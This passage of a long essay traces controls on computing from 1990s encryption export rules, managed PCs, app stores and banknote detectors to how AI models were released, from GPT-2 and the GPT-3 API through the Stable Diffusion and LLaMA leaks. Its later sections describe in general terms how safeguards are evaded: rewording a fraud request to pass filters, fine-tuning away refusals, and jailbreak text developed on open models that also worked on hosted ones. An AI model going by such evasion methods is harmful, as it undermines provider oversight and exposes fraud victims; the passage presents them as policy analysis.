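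In 1996 a federal judge agreed that source code was speech, and later that year she ruled the licensing rules unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeals panel also sided with Bernstein, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the rules let officials block publication without firm standards or prompt court review. The panel ruled only on source code, which people can read, and did not decide whether the same protection applied to the compiled code that computers run.

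The appeals court withdrew that opinion a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeals ruling, although people who defend publishing AI weights as free speech still cite it.

Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code on the internet without review if they sent the government a copy or the web address. The lawsuit was only one of several reasons for the change. American companies had long complained of losing sales to foreign competitors, and many members of Congress supported them.

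### Why a file escaped differently from a machine

As cheap computers became faster, officials gave up controlling exports of the less powerful machines but kept controls on the most powerful ones. In the 1999 briefing, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said officials could not check how every buyer used a product that sold 100,000 units a month, but he still wanted to monitor machines that companies built at a rate of one or five a year.

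Officials could also demand that a smuggled computer be moved after the sale, because it was a single physical object. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two cases from the late 1990s, both discovered too late to stop the sale. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and agreed to move them to a commercial centre after two years of negotiations. A Chinese military research institute obtained a Sun Microsystems computer through a dealer in Hong Kong, and it went back to the United States the same year.

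Nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it. The National Academies panel had written in 1991 that anyone who obtained a single copy of a program could easily smuggle it or send it over a telephone line. The panel thought the only sensible options were to lift controls on software that was already easy to get and to guard the rest closely, especially its source code. Raising the control threshold every few years made sense for computers because last year's supercomputer became less exceptional. But the first strong encryption program to leak gave everyone abroad lasting protection on computers they already owned. AI weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, but the largest models need expensive hardware, which governments now try to control separately.

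### What delay was worth

Supporters of export controls thought a temporary delay was enough, because a country that got a computer years late, paid more for it and had to run it without the maker's help would fall behind. Goodman and colleagues thought the policy had worked "beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, when there were few known cases of a hostile country secretly getting and using a Western supercomputer. The most powerful computer the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million calculations a second. The Cray-1, an American machine from 1976, had a peak of 160 million a second.

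The controls probably caused only part of that gap. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, mostly blames the Soviet Union's cumbersome political and economic system and its poor chip-making. Soviet policy also barred the country's designers from using Western parts. In India, engineers built their own parallel computers from chips they could buy freely, partly because of export conditions and high prices. They introduced the Param 8600 in 1992 and later installed Param machines in Russia, Germany and Canada.

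Restricting a country's access to better computers did not necessarily delay its weapons development. Hamre told reporters that the United States had designed its stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, and that "smaller machines just work longer". He added that many people were designing nuclear weapons without supercomputers, though he thought computing power still mattered for some work, such as nuclear simulations. The Russian contributors to the joint paper believed that better algorithms had largely made up for slow machines in their country's most important projects, though pride in that work may have influenced their view.

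For encryption, the case for delay depended on most people using whatever came with their software. PGP was difficult, and few people used it. For much of the 1990s, millions of people abroad used browsers with 40-bit keys, which an intelligence agency could break far more quickly than Doligez had. The 40-bit limit therefore probably kept much ordinary traffic readable for several years, even though anyone determined to hide a message could do so from 1991. The amount of useful intelligence this produced is still secret.

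Evidence from the police is also ambiguous. In the first figures American courts published on encryption in wiretaps, for 2000, state and local police reported 22 cases, and encryption did not stop investigators from getting the content in any of them. Either the controls had helped keep strong encryption out of common use, or it had never been as great an obstacle to wiretaps as the government feared.

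## From 1990: control returns through networks, updates and app stores

The 40-bit encryption limit on exported browsers worked mainly on people who kept the encryption their software came with. Much of the control that returned to personal computers after 1990 also relied on people keeping the defaults. Employers set the rules on a machine before handing it out, and makers later sold devices with restrictions already switched on. Owners who objected could often get around these controls, but most people had little reason to try.

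### How employers regained control of the desktop

From the early 1980s, offices connected personal computers to shared servers, which could require a password for the files they held, much as a host computer did. The password protected the server but not the computer on the desk. In Windows 95, anyone could press Cancel at the log-in box and use the machine without the network.

Windows NT, which Microsoft released for businesses in 1993, required users to log in before they could reach the desktop. In a company, the computer sent the name and password to a server called a domain controller, which approved or refused the log-in and could record the attempt where the employee could not alter it. NT could enforce this because it used the processor protections that DOS did not use. Programs could open files only through a protected part of the operating system, as on CTSS thirty years earlier.

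Requiring a log-in gives a company little control over users who can change the system's settings. Every Windows NT machine had an administrator account that could install software, alter system files and switch off the logs. Companies could keep the administrator password and give employees ordinary accounts, but many were slow to do so because a lot of 1990s software did not run properly without administrator rights.

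Windows 2000 made it much easier to set rules for thousands of machines at once. An administrator wrote a policy on the server, and each computer in the company's domain fetched it at startup and checked for changes about every 90 minutes. From 2001 a policy could include a list of the programs allowed to run. Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, observed that businesses could easily limit employees' computers to approved programs, and that libraries, schools and parents could do the same. This worried Zittrain, a law professor then at Oxford, because the lists also blocked useful programs that nobody had thought to approve.

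Employers could also repair or remove software remotely. Microsoft began selling a product for this in 1994, and in 2002 it released a free one that let companies choose which Windows fixes their machines received. In 1983 most data-processing managers could not have said where all their organisation's personal computers were, but managed computers now regularly sent a server a list of their installed programs.

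With mobile phones, employers could use the same controls outside the building. Once an employee enrols a phone in a management system, the employer can require a passcode, install apps and erase the phone remotely. Apple added support for these controls to the iPhone in 2010. Employees who enrol their own phones can usually delete the management settings, but they then lose access to the company's email and files. They have less choice with a phone the employer bought. Since 2014 companies have been able to register such phones with Apple, so that even an erased phone enrols itself again during setup.

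All these methods require the employer to have the administrator's password or the employee to agree to enrol. Someone who buys a computer for home use is its administrator. Windows XP brought NT's protections to home users in 2001, but the first account on a new home machine had full administrator rights.

By the 2000s, the closer control that Laudon had seen in networked offices in 1985 was routine. A company today can use the same tools to stop employees from running a downloaded AI model on a work laptop, but not on a home computer. It still has some influence over home computers, because its servers can refuse connections from machines it does not manage.

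### Control built in by the maker

Makers could restrict a machine they no longer owned by using digital signatures, which rely on the same kind of mathematics as PGP. A publisher computes a short number from a program's contents and signs it with a secret key. If anyone alters the program, the number changes. The user's computer can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge a signature without the secret key.

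A signature shows who signed a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is safe. Zittrain pointed out that someone could sign software with the equivalent of "Donald Duck". Windows XP warned users when it could not verify a publisher, but Zittrain thought few could respond sensibly, since they would find out whether a program worked only by running it. Microsoft went further with drivers, the programs that operate devices such as printers. It tested drivers that other companies submitted and signed those that passed. From 2007 the 64-bit versions of Windows blocked unsigned drivers by default.

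Someone could still avoid Windows NT's rules by restarting the computer from another disk, as with the office machines of the 1980s. Secure boot, which reached mainstream PCs with Windows 8 in 2012, makes this harder. The computer's built-in startup code uses a list of trusted keys to check the signature on the program that loads the operating system. That program then checks the next piece of software before running it. An intruder can still start the machine from another approved system, so protecting the files also requires encrypting the disk.

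PC makers install the keys, and almost all makers include Microsoft's. Microsoft initially required makers of ordinary Windows 8 computers to let owners turn secure boot off, but prohibited this on tablets with ARM processors, the type used in phones. From 2015 it let PC makers decide whether owners could turn it off. Most versions of Linux start on these machines because Microsoft has signed a small loading program for them.

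Secure boot has also shown that approval is hard to withdraw. In 2023 researchers found that malicious software called BlackLotus was using an old, flawed Windows startup file to get past the check. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, but the old copy still had a valid signature, and blocking it would have stopped some computers and recovery disks from starting.

Apple combined signatures with a store. The first iPhone, in 2007, ran only Apple's own programs, and the App Store opened in July 2008. Apple reviews the apps developers submit, and the phone runs only programs with a signature that traces back to Apple. Companies can get a certificate to distribute apps to their own staff, but Apple can cancel it. In January 2019 Apple cancelled Facebook's certificate after Facebook used it to give members of the public an app that collected data about their phone use. Facebook's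 internal iPhone apps stopped working for about a day.

| Control | Who holds the key | Whether the owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Processor protection on a PC | Whoever has the administrator account | Yes, because the owner of a home PC is the administrator |
| Signed programs on a PC | The publisher, with a certificate from a firm that the operating system trusts | Usually, by clicking past a warning |
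| Secure boot on a PC | The PC's maker and Microsoft | On most machines, in the startup settings |
| App signing on an iPhone | Apple | Hardly at all. Owners can sign apps for themselves with a free account, but these expire after a week |

iPhone owners have sometimes exploited flaws in Apple's software to remove the restrictions, a practice called jailbreaking. US regulators made it lawful in 2010 under an exception to copyright law. But Apple's updates fix the flaws, so an owner may have to choose between keeping the freedom and getting the latest security repairs.

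### Copiers and software that refuse banknotes

The controls that employers and manufacturers impose mostly protect the machine, its user or somebody's business. Banknote detection is unusual because it works on privately owned machines to prevent a crime against other people.

By 1993 one maker of colour copiers had built a banknote detector into its newest machines, according to the National Academies' *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). A Canon patent describes such a copier, which scans a page four times. The first scan finds roughly where a banknote lies, and the second finds its exact position and angle. The third checks for the note's official seal where it should be. If the seal is there, the copier prints solid black over the image on the fourth scan. The machines could store 32 images, four for each of eight currencies. They also would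 not work if someone disabled the detector.

The National Academies panel expected this to deter casual counterfeiters only for a while, because people could get around any fixed rule once they knew it. It also warned that nobody would buy an expensive copier that refused lawful documents because they looked like money. It suggested that many countries print the same easily recognised mark on their notes, so that a machine would not need to store a picture of each one. Colour copiers later worked this way. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) describes how they look for the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles on many countries' notes.

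A forger with a home computer could scan a note, clean up the image and print it without using a copier, so home computers needed a different system. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich industrial countries, authorised work on one in May 2000, and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group announced it in 2004. Currency News, a trade publication, reports that the system's main component is a digital watermark from the company Digimarc, hidden in the artwork of the notes. When software or a device detects a protected note, it refuses to process the image.

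The central banks supplied the detector as a compiled library, which runs but is hard for people to read. In *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, Murdoch and Laurie list Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, HP printers and Canon scanners among the first products to use it. The central banks' group says the technology cannot track what anyone does with a computer. Some colour copiers, however, already printed their serial number in tiny dots on every copy so that investigators could trace a forged note to a machine. The 1993 panel wanted a law to require such marks, which would have given privately owned copiers and printers an audit trail.

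Only a few companies had to agree because a casual forger needs to scan, edit and print, and a block at any of these stages may stop the attempt. A small number of firms made most of the scanners and printers sold, and Photoshop was the leading image editor. The companies also gave up very little, since the software was free, as Pinsent Masons' *Don't bother trying to scan and print your banknotes* reported, and few customers had a lawful reason to copy money. Copy protection in the 1980s, by contrast, had inconvenienced paying customers.

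The agreements were voluntary, but the companies knew that legislation might follow if they refused. European Voice (2004) reported that the EU's anti-fraud office had put a compulsory scheme "on ice" to see whether voluntary agreements would be enough. An expert at the European Central Bank said that the bank and the European Commission reserved the right to start work on a law if the talks failed.

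People could still get around the detector. Murdoch found that some minor changes to an image prevented the software from recognising a banknote. A forger could also use an open-source image editor, whose published code would let anyone delete a detector and rebuild the program. The system also does not affect criminals with printing presses. Its effect on amateurs is hard to measure because, as the 1993 panel observed, nobody can easily prove that a particular feature prevented a forgery. The central banks evidently still find it worth paying for, as their group, which now has 36 members, extended Digimarc's contract to the end of 2029 in an agreement that took effect in 2023.

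The system is a precedent for preventing harm on machines that other people own, but it depends on central banks printing the notes, which lets them put the same hidden signal on every one. Nobody can put such a signal on every dangerous question that someone might ask an AI model. A banknote detector also only needs to stop most amateurs, because one person with a home printer does limited damage.

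### Zittrain's prediction

Zittrain (2006) argued that personal computers and the internet were valuable because they were "generative", meaning that anyone could write a program and distribute it widely without asking permission. The same openness let malicious code spread. If users could run any program, someone could trick them into running a harmful one, whichever operating system they had. The worms of the early 2000s had mostly been a nuisance, but he thought a destructive one could stop payrolls and airline check-in or wipe hospital records.

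He expected frightened consumers to turn to "information appliances", which run only the programs their maker or seller chooses. His main example was the TiVo, a video recorder that most owners did not realise was a computer. He also expected PCs to become more like appliances, as people set them to refuse unapproved software. Buyers would give up more than they knew, because they could not put a value on programs that nobody had written yet.

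Zittrain thought automatic updates made this more serious because makers could change a product after selling it. Just before the 2001 Super Bowl, the satellite broadcaster DirecTV sent a signal that disabled the cards in receivers that people had altered to watch without paying. Apple used an update to remove an iTunes feature that let people stream their music to others over the internet. Zittrain reasoned that once a company could change products it had already sold, governments and courts could order it to do so.

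Zittrain (2008), in *The Future of the Internet*, made the same prediction more forcefully, warning of mass demand for lockdown. He included the iPhone among the "tethered appliances" that only their vendors or selected partners could easily modify. Zittrain (2009), in *The End of the Generative Internet*, described the open period since the Apple II of 1977 as an anomaly.

He was right about where much of computing would go. Smartphones outsold PCs for the first time in late 2010, and the iPhone was locked. He was also right that governments would use the gatekeeper. In 2017 Apple removed apps for getting around China's internet censorship from its Chinese store, because Chinese law required a licence for them. On a PC, the authorities would have had to block each program's website or find its users.

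The evidence that fear of abuse caused the shift is much weaker. People had many other reasons to buy a phone that was also a camera, a map and a music player. The App Store also made the iPhone more open than it had been in 2007, when outside developers could offer only web pages and many of them complained about it.

PCs themselves stayed open. In 2012 Microsoft sold a tablet whose version of Windows could install new programs only from Microsoft's store. Customers bought so few that the company wrote off $900 million the next year. The tablet also had few good apps, so its failure does not prove that buyers were rejecting the restrictions. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England, which was close to what Zittrain had feared, but Windows users could still install whatever they liked afterwards. Companies repaired their machines and tightened their updates. Microsoft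 had also added a firewall and automatic updates to Windows over the years, which reduced the pressure for a complete lockdown.

Zittrain did not want PCs to stay completely open. He suggested, among other things, a computer that could switch between a "safe" mode and an "experimental" one for unfamiliar programs. Google's Chromebook laptops, on sale since 2011, have a similar choice of modes. They normally start only Google's approved system, but an owner can switch to a developer mode that allows other software. Switching erases the files on the machine. A school that manages its pupils' Chromebooks can block developer mode.

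### Europe reopens the iPhone while Google registers developers

Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other companies' stores. The law still allows Apple to take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the phone's security, so Apple checks and signs every app. It checks apps from other stores mainly for malware, fraud and serious faults, and can still block them as unsafe but not for their content. In February 2025 an independent store offered users in the EU a pornography app that Apple's own store would have rejected. Apple objected publicly but said that the EU required it to allow the app.

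Android has moved in the opposite direction, toward tighter control. From the first Android phones in 2008, owners could change a setting and install apps from almost anywhere, a practice called sideloading. In August 2025, Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, including those distributed outside its store (Google, 2025). From September 2026, this requirement was to apply to every app installed on certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand.

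The rule that took effect there on 30 September 2026 was narrower. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, it initially covered only apps from seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout will begin in January 2027 with the same seven stores and extend to every source of apps over several months. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations. Students and hobbyists can get a limited account without a fee or government identification, and can share their apps with up to 50 devices.

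Owners can opt out of the check, but doing so takes time. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The owner opens the developer options, switches on a setting for unverified apps, unlocks the phone again and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. After restarting the phone, the owner must wait 24 hours and return to the setting to allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. Google wants to protect people from scammers who talk them into installing a harmful app. The delay probably helps, because it gives a victim time to hang up and ask someone else. It is unlikely to stop an owner who wants a particular program and can wait a day.

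Twenty years earlier, Zittrain had described a very similar system, a "license to code" that would at first require only a verifiable identity behind each piece of software. Governments could later demand that a company revoke the licence of a program or its author. Google's system is milder, since device owners can override it, but it gives one company a register of nearly everyone who writes Android apps. The system has little bearing on open-weight models, because a registered app for running models could load any weights the owner had downloaded, and the register would identify only the app's developer.

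### How long people went without each control

The table shows the time from the first popular machine without a control to the first mainstream product that restored it. Many organisations took years longer to start using the products they had bought.

| Control | Absent from | Restored or introduced | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-in to an office computer, checked and recorded by a server | 1981, IBM PC | 1993, Windows NT | 12 |
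| Processor protection in the standard operating system | 1981, IBM PC | 1993 for offices, 2001 for homes | 12 and 20 |
| Central rules for many machines at once | 1981, IBM PC | 2000, Windows 2000 | 19 |
| Startup limited to approved system software | 1981, IBM PC | 2012, Windows 8 | 31 |
| Review of programs before people can run them | 1977, Apple II | 2008, App Store | 31 |
| Refusal to edit images of banknotes | 1990, Photoshop | 2004, Photoshop CS and others | 14 |
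| Identity check on Android developers outside Google's store | 2008, first Android phones | 2026, in four countries | 18 |

Computing centres had no real equivalent of the last three, since their staff seldom asked what a program was for. App review is therefore a stronger control over software than most mainframe users had faced. Limits on processor time, which were central to the old system, never returned to the desktop, because the machines were too cheap to need rationing.

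Most of these controls came with new products, so people who kept an old computer or an old copy of Photoshop avoided them. Android verification, by contrast, applies to phones running Android 7, released in 2016, or later. Google can impose it on phones that people bought years ago because those phones still receive software from the company. People can run a copy of a model's weights on their own computers without any such connection to its developer.

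## 2019 to 2024: AI behind an API, and the first released weights

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes and at first released the weights of only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse.

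The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million weights. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that each delay gave the company time to look for misuse of one model before it released the next. OpenAI shared the larger models early with outside research groups and watched online forums known for spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no sign that they had built anything, and most seemed to know little about the technology. The search could not reveal much about governments or skilled criminals, who do not usually discuss their plans in public.

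Meanwhile, students at two universities had independently reproduced GPT-2. One, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI accepted that secrecy no longer offered much protection by the time it released the largest version. The staged release had delayed full publication by nine months, much as export controls had delayed the spread of fast computers.

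### GPT-3 and the application form

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020, customers sent text to the company's computers through an API and received the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could cut off harmful uses, which it could not do once the weights were public. The first reason would have favoured an API even if GPT-3 had been harmless.

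Developers needed OpenAI's approval to launch an application built on GPT-3. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a guide for developers, this rule covered any application with more than five users, even if they were all colleagues. OpenAI could cancel the access of anyone who launched without approval, and might block them permanently.

*Completing the pre-launch review request* (Tingiris, 2021) describes the form, which asked for contact details, a link to the developer's LinkedIn profile, a video of the application running, and answers about its purpose and the developer's plans for growth. Reviewers considered who would use the application, how risky it was and what the developer would do about misuse. They were most wary of open-ended tools that let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it would not allow tools that generate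 tweets or Instagram posts.

Approval often came with conditions, such as a limit on how quickly each user could send requests or a requirement that a person check the output. In *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, Garg advised other developers that charging for an application improved its chances of approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were running and tens of thousands of developers were using the API.

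The case of the game designer Jason Rohrer shows how OpenAI could enforce its conditions. In 2020 he built Project December, a website where people could create chatbots with GPT-3. In July 2021 a newspaper described how one man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to handle the sudden interest. Within days of the article, the company told him it was worried that people could train the chatbots to be racist or sexual, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused, partly because he considered the conversations private. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that OpenAI then began to cut him off. His own chatbot, Samantha, ran for a while on weaker models before he shut it down.

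### What the reviewer could see and the operator could not

OpenAI's reviewers asked developers directly what their projects were for, whereas an operator in the 1960s saw an account number and a deck of cards and seldom asked about a job's purpose. The reviewers were more like the department heads at Virginia Polytechnic, who judged a project once, after which the computing staff went by its number. An approved developer's API key, a secret code sent with each request, worked in much the same way as that number.

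The company could not tell from the form what an application's users would type months later. But the users' requests were readable text, unlike an operator's binary cards, so the company could monitor them with software. In early 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read.

OpenAI monitored the use of GPT-3 and stopped hundreds of people from misusing it, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found advertisements for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the model's answers to prevent long misleading articles, but a later trial suggested that the caps made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

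OpenAI relaxed its controls in stages. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list for new developers but kept the review (OpenAI, 2021). From 25 October 2022 developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer. Two weeks later OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications at all. OpenAI said in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that better automated monitoring had made this possible. The change probably also saved a great deal of labour, since someone had to read every form.

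Three weeks after the registration rule ended, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. A chatbot that will discuss almost anything is the kind of open-ended application that had most worried the reviewers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, still require advance approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and for any service that gives other people direct access to the company's models.

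### One request through a hosted service

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for an email that appears to come from a bank and tells customers to confirm their passwords. The provider may first require an account and a payment method. If the request comes through an API, the provider can identify the account by its key and limit its usage. The provider's usage policy forbids fraud and impersonation, but other layers have to enforce it.

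An input filter, a program separate from the main model, may recognise the request and block it. If it doesn't, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to decline such requests. If the model writes the email anyway, an output filter can check the text before the user sees it. OpenAI's early filter for GPT-3 sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. The company deliberately made it cautious, so it flagged harmless text more often.

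The service also keeps a log. In 2023 OpenAI set a default of 30 days for keeping data that customers sent through its API. A provider that finds a pattern of fraud in the log can suspend the account, and it can replace or withdraw a model that proves too easy to misuse. Providers also replace models for ordinary reasons. When OpenAI released one version of GPT-3.5 in March 2023, it planned to make a newer version the default in April and promised to support the March version until at least June.

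| Layer | What it does | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Identifies the customer and limits use | Stays on the provider's computers |
| Usage policy | States what customers may not do | A licence can repeat the rules, but the developer can no longer enforce them by closing an account |
| Input filter | Blocks some requests before the model receives them | Stays with the provider, unless the user installs one |
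| Trained refusal | Makes the model decline some requests | Travels with the weights |
| Output filter | Blocks some answers before the user sees them | Stays with the provider, unless the user installs one |
| Log | Records requests and answers | Stays on the provider's computers |
| Suspension | Shuts out a customer | Has no effect on a copy |
| Withdrawal | Ends everyone's access to a model | Has no effect on a copy |

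A careful fraudster could get past several of these layers by asking for a polite message reminding customers to update their details, which thousands of honest businesses also want. But the provider's logs may show the same account asking for versions in the names of twenty different banks. Someone with a downloaded model faces only the trained refusal, and can try to get around it as often as they like without anyone noticing.

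### Stable Diffusion

In 2022 OpenAI also widened access to DALL·E 2, a hosted model that made images from written descriptions. It began in March with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and in April it started admitting about 1,000 people a week. The service blocked requests for images of public figures or anything the company considered too offensive.

A smaller company, Stability AI, planned to release the weights of a similar model, Stable Diffusion. It too began in stages, giving them first to researchers who applied, of whom there were just over a thousand according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). But the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered a hosted version, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI published them for everyone on 22 August. A week later,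 the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing". He explained that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home.

Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, but the filter was in the accompanying code, not the weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that users could easily remove it, just as office workers could get around the password programs of the 1980s.

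OpenAI dropped DALL·E's waiting list in September, a month after Stable Diffusion came out. Competition may have hurried the decision, although the company had been admitting more people since the spring. DALL·E kept its filters, but people could now use an image model of roughly the same quality without them.

Some of the resulting harm is well documented. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people had used open image models to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Such fakes had long been possible with Photoshop, but they took skill that the new models did not require. Some of the models could run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping the spread of the models was generally not feasible. They favoured action against versions made specifically for this purpose and against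 the websites that distributed the images.

### LLaMA and the impossibility of recall

Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023 and tried to limit who received its weights by considering researchers' applications case by case. About a week later, someone leaked the weights, and people began sharing them directly between their own computers.

Meta could refuse further applications and ask websites to take down their copies, but neither step affected copies that people already had. The model ran without contacting Meta, so the company could not stop it by closing an account or cutting a connection. Apple was able to disable Facebook's internal apps in 2019 because iPhones checked whether a certificate was still valid. LLaMA's weights were files of numbers that any suitable program could use. Seger and colleagues note that such files are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and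 that people can pass them on without leaving a trace.

The leak showed that a restricted release could become a public one. Meta had intended to give the weights to selected researchers for study, but each approved recipient was another possible source of a leak. A provider avoids that risk if it keeps the weights on its own computers and lets researchers query the model there, but the researchers can then examine less of how the model works.

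In July 2023 Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, but anyone could download them for free. Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove such refusals. Nobel and colleagues mention an altered version, "badLlama", that had none of the original safeguards.

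Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that published weights are of little use to most people without expensive hardware or a hosting service. They have reason to stress this problem because they want governments to pay for public alternatives, but the costs are real. Hosting services can bring back accounts and logs, but users can choose between services, and those with enough hardware don't need one.

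### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues tried to settle what was distinctive about open models before arguing over whether they were dangerous. They named five properties:

- More people can get the model. Developers may restrict who is allowed to have it, but they can rarely enforce the restriction.
- Users can change the model more freely, including its safeguards.
- Users can adapt and run it on their own hardware, without sending confidential data to anyone.
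- The developer cannot take back copies that people already have.
- The developer cannot normally see or moderate how people use it.

Some of these differences are matters of degree. OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its hosted models, which could also weaken their safeguards, although the company could inspect the training data first. The fifth property is weakest when people use a service that specialises in hosting models. Such a service knows which models it runs, so a developer could ask it to help with monitoring. A general cloud company that rents out computers may not know which models its customers run.

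### Risk compared with what?

The list alone does not show how much harm a release will cause. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with hosted models, web searches or older software. For example, releasing a model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well.

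Their method has six steps. The analyst first identifies who might misuse the model and how, then establishes how serious the threat already is without open models and how well existing defences work. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the additional risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and to sexual images made without consent. They judged the marginal risk of cyberattacks to be low, because criminals already had automated tools for finding flaws in software, defenders could use AI for the same purpose, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for such an attack. They judged the marginal risk of the sexual images to be considerable, because open models had made them much easier to produce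 and the defences were poor.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They said this did not make the studies wrong. On biological weapons, they cited two recent experiments in which giving people a language model did not significantly improve their access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone. Those experiments tested the models of the time, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the answer to change as models improved. Several of them worked for organisations that published or hosted open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their method can produce results unwelcome to such organisations, as it did for images.

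Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but the result depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, each release may add little risk, while ten releases together add a lot. An analyst could account for this by also comparing the new model with what was available several years earlier. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method also does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits, and that it cannot assess a danger nobody has thought of.

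### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues had reached a more cautious conclusion a few months earlier. They agreed that publishing software and AI models had done more good than harm so far. They thought existing models were probably not yet capable enough for the worst uses, such as helping to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. But they expected that some models soon would be, and argued that developers should not publish those, at least at first.

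Supporters of open release often argue that defenders can find and fix flaws faster when everyone can inspect the product. Seger and colleagues thought openness helped defenders less with AI than with ordinary software. Programmers can often correct a software bug quickly, but a flaw in a model's behaviour may take a long time to understand and have no simple repair. Even when a developer releases a better version, people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

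Attackers can also use open models to find ways around the safeguards of hosted ones, even if the provider keeps its own weights secret. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used two open models to develop text that made a model ignore its safeguards. The same text also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Seger and colleagues suggested other ways to get some of the benefits of open release. Developers could widen access gradually, give outside researchers and auditors deeper access to a model than ordinary customers have, and give the public more say in decisions about the model. Under all of these proposals, the developer would still control who gets access, and an insurer would not have the privacy of running a model in its own office. Seger and colleagues accepted that the alternatives had shortcomings.

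Both papers accept that release is irreversible. They differ mainly over what to do while the evidence is poor. Kapoor and colleagues wanted proof of added risk before governments imposed heavy burdens on open developers, since restrictions would harm research, competition and privacy. Seger and colleagues wanted a careful assessment before each release of a highly capable model, because a developer that waits can still publish later. The case for waiting is stronger for the few models that might help someone kill large numbers of people than for models whose harms society can contain after they appear.

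### The US government's advice in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The report, which also focused on marginal risk, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to monitor the risks, build the expertise to judge them and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

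This was a reasonable reading of the evidence on the models then available. However, if officials learned through monitoring that a published model was dangerous, they could restrict later releases but could not recall the existing copies.

Circumstances have changed since that advice was given. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and open models have come much closer to the best hosted ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate that open models trail by six months to a year, and notes that governments still have no clear procedure for deciding when to move from monitoring to restriction.

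## 2025 and 2026: what open models can do, who can run them and which safeguards last

By 2025 researchers were measuring in months how far open-weight models trailed hosted ones. They find the first hosted model that scored about as well as a given open model on a set of tests, then count the time between the two releases. For dangerous abilities, this gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with those abilities and run it without a provider's filters.

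### How far open models trail

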